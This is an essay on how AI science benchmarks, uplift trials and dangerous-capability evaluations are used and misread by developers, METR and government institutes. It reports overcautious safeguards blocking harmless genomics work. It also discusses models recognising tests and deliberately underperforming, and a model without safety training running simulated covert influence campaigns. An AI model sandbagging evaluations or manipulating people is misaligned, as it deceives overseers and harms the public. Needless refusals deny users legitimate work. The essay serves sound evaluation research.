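Testing whether a benchmark predicts discoveries requires forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. *FrontierMath* and the olympiad look like good predictors now partly because the discoveries have already happened, which makes it easy to pick out the exams whose scores rose beforehand. A fair test would start by publishing exam scores for a group of models, including internal ones, along with a list of open problems and a budget for each attempt. Forecasters would then estimate each model's chance of solving each problem before any model tried.

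The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. For *N* forecasts it is

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *pᵢ* is the forecast probability and *oᵢ* is 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. One group of forecasters could see each model's exam scores, release date and budget, and another only the last two. If the first group did better, the exam scores would have added something beyond general progress.

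Knowing each model's success rate might improve forecasts only slightly. Suppose one model solves 2% of the problems and another solves 20%. A forecaster who gave both models an 11% chance on every problem would get a Brier score of 0.098, and one who knew the exact rates would get 0.090. Detecting such a small gap would take many problems and several models, so three famous results from two companies are not enough.

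The test would also have to record every attempt, including those that ran out of money or produced a false proof. Otherwise a company could inflate its success rate by trying more problems and announcing only the solutions. Using open problems would also reduce contamination. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* warns that earlier exposure may distort tests based on past discoveries, and proposes testing in fields where experts keep producing new results.

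Someone independent of the developers would need to judge importance, preferably by ranking the problems before anyone knew which ones the models had solved. Citations are easy to count, but a paper can gain them quickly because its field is crowded or its authors are well known, rather than because it is important. *TastyBench: Toward Measuring Research Taste in LLM* used the speed at which papers gain citations, but calls that a flawed measure.

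A pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how to compare models as research assistants without waiting for a discovery. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

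Random assignment makes it less likely that the better researchers chose the better model, which is a problem in any comparison of announced discoveries. With more models, researchers could check whether exam scores predict the size of the speed-up. But METR had already chosen the problem, and the result could be measured with a clock. For a finding like ART, forecasters would have to choose a date far enough ahead for laboratories to work out what the system does.

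## How developers and governments use science benchmark scores

Finding out how valuable a discovery like ART is can take years. A developer has to decide much sooner whether to release a new model and which requests to block, so it relies heavily on tests. Developers cite the results to show scientists that a model is useful and to argue that it lacks certain dangerous abilities. The same score can be good evidence for one of these conclusions and almost no evidence for the other.

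### Which science tests developers report

There are three main arguments for including specialised science benchmarks when evaluating the most capable models. First, the leading models are now only a question or two apart on GPQA Diamond, so it no longer helps anyone choose between them. Second, developers want to automate research, including research on AI, and Anthropic checks whether each new model could substitute for its own scientists and engineers. Third, scientific skills can be dangerous, because a model that can explain why a virus culture failed could explain it to someone who wants to make a weapon.

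The table gives examples of how developers and their outside testers have used such tests this year.

| Model | Science tests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierScience Research | Show usefulness |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | LifeSciBench | Show usefulness |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Virology Capabilities Test, Bio-Probe | Assess biological risk |
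| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | LABBench2 | Show usefulness |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science, tests of bioinformatics, protein design and organic chemistry | Show usefulness |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Designing RNA sequences, predicting which altered virus shells can still package DNA, exercises with people | Assess biological risk |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has safeguards that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

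Anthropic chooses which version to test according to the purpose. It assessed biological risk on Mythos 5.1 to measure what the model can do when nothing blocks it. The score table on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives Fable 5.2's results at the highest effort setting and, unless marked otherwise, with safeguards on. Testing with safeguards on is sensible here because scientists who use Fable get them too. A blocked question makes Fable less useful but isn't evidence of what the underlying model knows. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its LifeSciBench comparison because of such refusals.

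Tools and harnesses also vary. Anthropic reports Humanity's Last Exam among its search tasks and publishes a blocklist for it, which should reduce the risk of the model finding the answers online. But Anthropic generally takes other companies' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, so two scores in the same row of a table may come from different setups.

### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

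A claim that a model is useful depends on a high score, and is wrong if the model scored well without having the ability, for instance by memorising the answers. Low scores are used to support claims that a model is not dangerous, but a model that has the ability may still do badly if a safeguard blocks the questions or the harness rejects badly formatted output, as probably happened to GPT-OSS-120B in Corral. To rule out an ability, evaluators therefore have to test the model with safeguards off, good tools and enough attempts.

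Suppose that 20% of new models could help someone make a weapon, and that an exam in virology catches nearly all of them. Able models pass 95% of the time, but so do 60% of the models that couldn't help. If *a* is the share of models that are able, and able and unable models fail with probabilities *f* and *g*, the chance that a model is able despite failing is

*af* / [*af* + (1 − *a*)*g*].

The table applies this formula, and the matching one for a pass, to three invented cases. In the second case, poor testing halves every model's chance of passing. In the third, the exam is saturated, so all able models and 98% of the others pass.

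| Case | Chance that a model is able if it passes | Chance that it is able if it fails | Share of models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good testing | 28% | 3% | 33% |
| Poor testing | 28% | 16% | 67% |
| Saturated exam | 20% | 0% | 2% |

With good testing, a pass raises the probability that a model has the dangerous ability only from 20% to 28%, while a fail lowers it to 3%. The exam can therefore help rule the ability out, but it can't establish that a model has it. Poor testing removes most of the reassurance that a fail provides. When the exam is saturated, a fail is just as informative, but almost no model fails.

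The Virology Capabilities Test has followed a similar course. High scores evidently didn't mean that a model could make a beginner competent in the lab, since few novices who used models finished the core tasks in the laboratory trial. A low score would be more informative, because a model that can't troubleshoot a virus experiment on paper probably can't guide anyone through one. But leading models now score far above the experts, so the test can no longer provide that reassurance about them.

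A low benchmark score rules out danger only if the benchmark tests something the dangerous task requires. A program that designs proteins can't answer written questions about virology, but it could still help a skilled person who intends harm.

In an Anthropic test outside biology, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training planned and ran simulated covert influence campaigns. It scored in the range linked to one of the company's danger thresholds, but Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and the campaigns' targets were simulated people.

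A model could also do badly on purpose. A study in METR's *Notes*, a series of informal research updates, looked at 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 tests of their abilities. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in a behaviour test looks fake. A model has to suspect that it is taking a test for dangerous abilities before it can deliberately fail it, though recognising a test doesn't mean the model will underperform. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists as one limit of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

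### Anthropic's biology thresholds

The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included LAB-Bench, virology tasks and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, and it treated that as enough reason to release the model with stricter safeguards, without requiring proof that the model was dangerous.

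This kind of reasoning gets harder to apply once models pass most of the tests. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a revised policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, which puts less weight on fixed capability thresholds and more on overall risk assessment. Mythos Preview saturated many of the specific tests. Anthropic also ran trials with human participants for that model, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario.

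The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. A model can be seriously dangerous in expert hands and still fall below CB-2, which requires it to replace the experts. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in August, so judgements made before and after the change are harder to compare.

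Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests. It still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and Anthropic judged that these limit its ability to substitute for scarce experts. The company released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1.

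The published evidence for Mythos 5.2, released in November, came largely from exercises with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders then rated their reports.

| Evidence from the exercises | Result |
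|---|---|
| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who said they couldn't have finished in time without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between two models released less than two months apart, which is hard to call a small change. But that figure is the graders' guess, and the second row is the participants' opinion, so both are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams who worked without the model. The low feasibility scores are better evidence that Mythos 5.2 remains below CB-2, because an unworkable plan can't replace an expert's. Anthropic also found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. A written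 biology exam would be unlikely to detect these failures of judgement.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 but objects that outsiders can't tell what result would have changed the decision. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." This is a reasonable worry about any method that compares each model with the previous one. Eight successive improvements of 10% could each look modest but would together more than double the original ability.

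Besides making such comparisons, Anthropic checks whether particular weaknesses persist, which gives its reasoning a fixed reference point. But the weaknesses might not protect anyone if the user is an expert, who could discard the bad ideas and keep the good ones. The time saved matters more for such a user, and that figure rose sharply.

Safeguards can also wrongly block harmless research. Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity, in another programming language. Fable's safeguards immediately flagged the request and gave the option of passing it to an older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in areas such as virology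 and toxicology. A geneticist's experience of the model can therefore change greatly within a month even though its underlying ability stays the same.

### Why METR finds research ability harder to measure

Developers have a similar problem with tests of whether models can do AI research. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h*, the model's chance of success can be written as

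1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ],

where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Estimating *h* accurately requires some tasks that the model usually fails. By January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few of those left for the newest models.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons, which measure how long a task they can complete, are doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

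Longer tasks are expensive to set up because people have to do them too. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, those tasks would soon be too easy for models.

The estimates also depend on how accurately METR has timed people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the horizons, although it could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled.

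Tasks without checkable answers are harder still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. Both findings can be true only if a model can pass METR's bar without designing evaluations that its staff find useful. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

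A checkable task can also make a model look more useful than it is, because the check covers only part of what people want. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios compare an extrapolation with results on a different kind of task, so they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can take over 27 hours of a researcher's ordinary work.

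The risk assessment has moved towards measuring the speed of research directly. Anthropic says in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of its development. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside the company in the autumn, possibly as much as three times, so a doubling can't be ruled out. He also disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed its threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

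### When the developer writes the test

OpenAI built FrontierScience, LifeSciBench, GeneBench-Pro and BioBasicsBench, and reported that its own models led on at least the first two. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences. Such reports can mislead readers even if the developer doesn't cheat. If four equally good models from different companies took ten unpublished benchmarks, any given company's model would have a 94% chance of coming first on at least one of them (1 − 0.75¹⁰). If that company published only the benchmarks that its model led, readers would see a lead that didn't exist.

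OpenAI's best reply is that it filtered FrontierScience against its own models, which probably put them at a disadvantage. This is a good answer to the suspicion that OpenAI chose questions to suit its models at the time, but the disadvantage may not last. Reviewers picked Terminal-Bench-Science tasks that were hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet GPT-6 Astra did far better on the benchmark within weeks. Filtering also doesn't change who chooses the subjects, writes the rubrics and supplies the judge. OpenAI also uses LifeSciBench to improve its models, so later ones may do well on it because the company worked on those particular skills.

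There is still a case for letting developers build benchmarks, because they can pay hundreds of scientists to write and review tasks, which few universities could afford. Their models' scores would be more convincing if developers released enough tasks for outsiders to audit, used judges from several companies and let someone else run the comparison.

Developers have the opposite incentive when they test for dangerous abilities, because a low score lets them release a model with fewer restrictions. They therefore gain from testing the model badly. It can help to compare what a developer announces about a model's abilities with what it reports about the model's risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, while the biology exercises found poor judgement about what is new. Both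 can be accurate, since the announcement reports the best results and the exercises cover a range of attempts in another field. But ruling out a dangerous ability requires knowing the best a model has done, so a developer's risk assessment should include the best results it announces.

Outside evaluators reduce the conflict of interest but still depend on the developer. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks with ten business days of access. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A short test can find an ability that the developer missed, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a better harness or another week might have revealed it.

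### What government evaluators do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for serious risks. The system card for Mythos 5.2 includes the institute's results in the section on alignment, which concerns how the model behaves rather than how much science it knows. METR works with the institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The international network that wrote the guide to automated testing also spreads common methods among national evaluators.

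Governments influence developers' own tests through the law. Anthropic has a framework for assessing risk under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without safety training, and Anthropic considers their findings when making decisions about release. Governments can also restrict models directly. Patro recounts that the United States imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos on 12 June, three days after their release, and lifted them after a couple of weeks of negotiations. It is unclear how much any test score influenced either decision.

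A public institute has an advantage in both uses of a score because it has no model to sell and can keep its questions secret without asking customers to trust a company's marketing. But to rule out a dangerous ability, it still needs the developer to provide the version without safeguards, along with enough time and computing power to test that version at its best.
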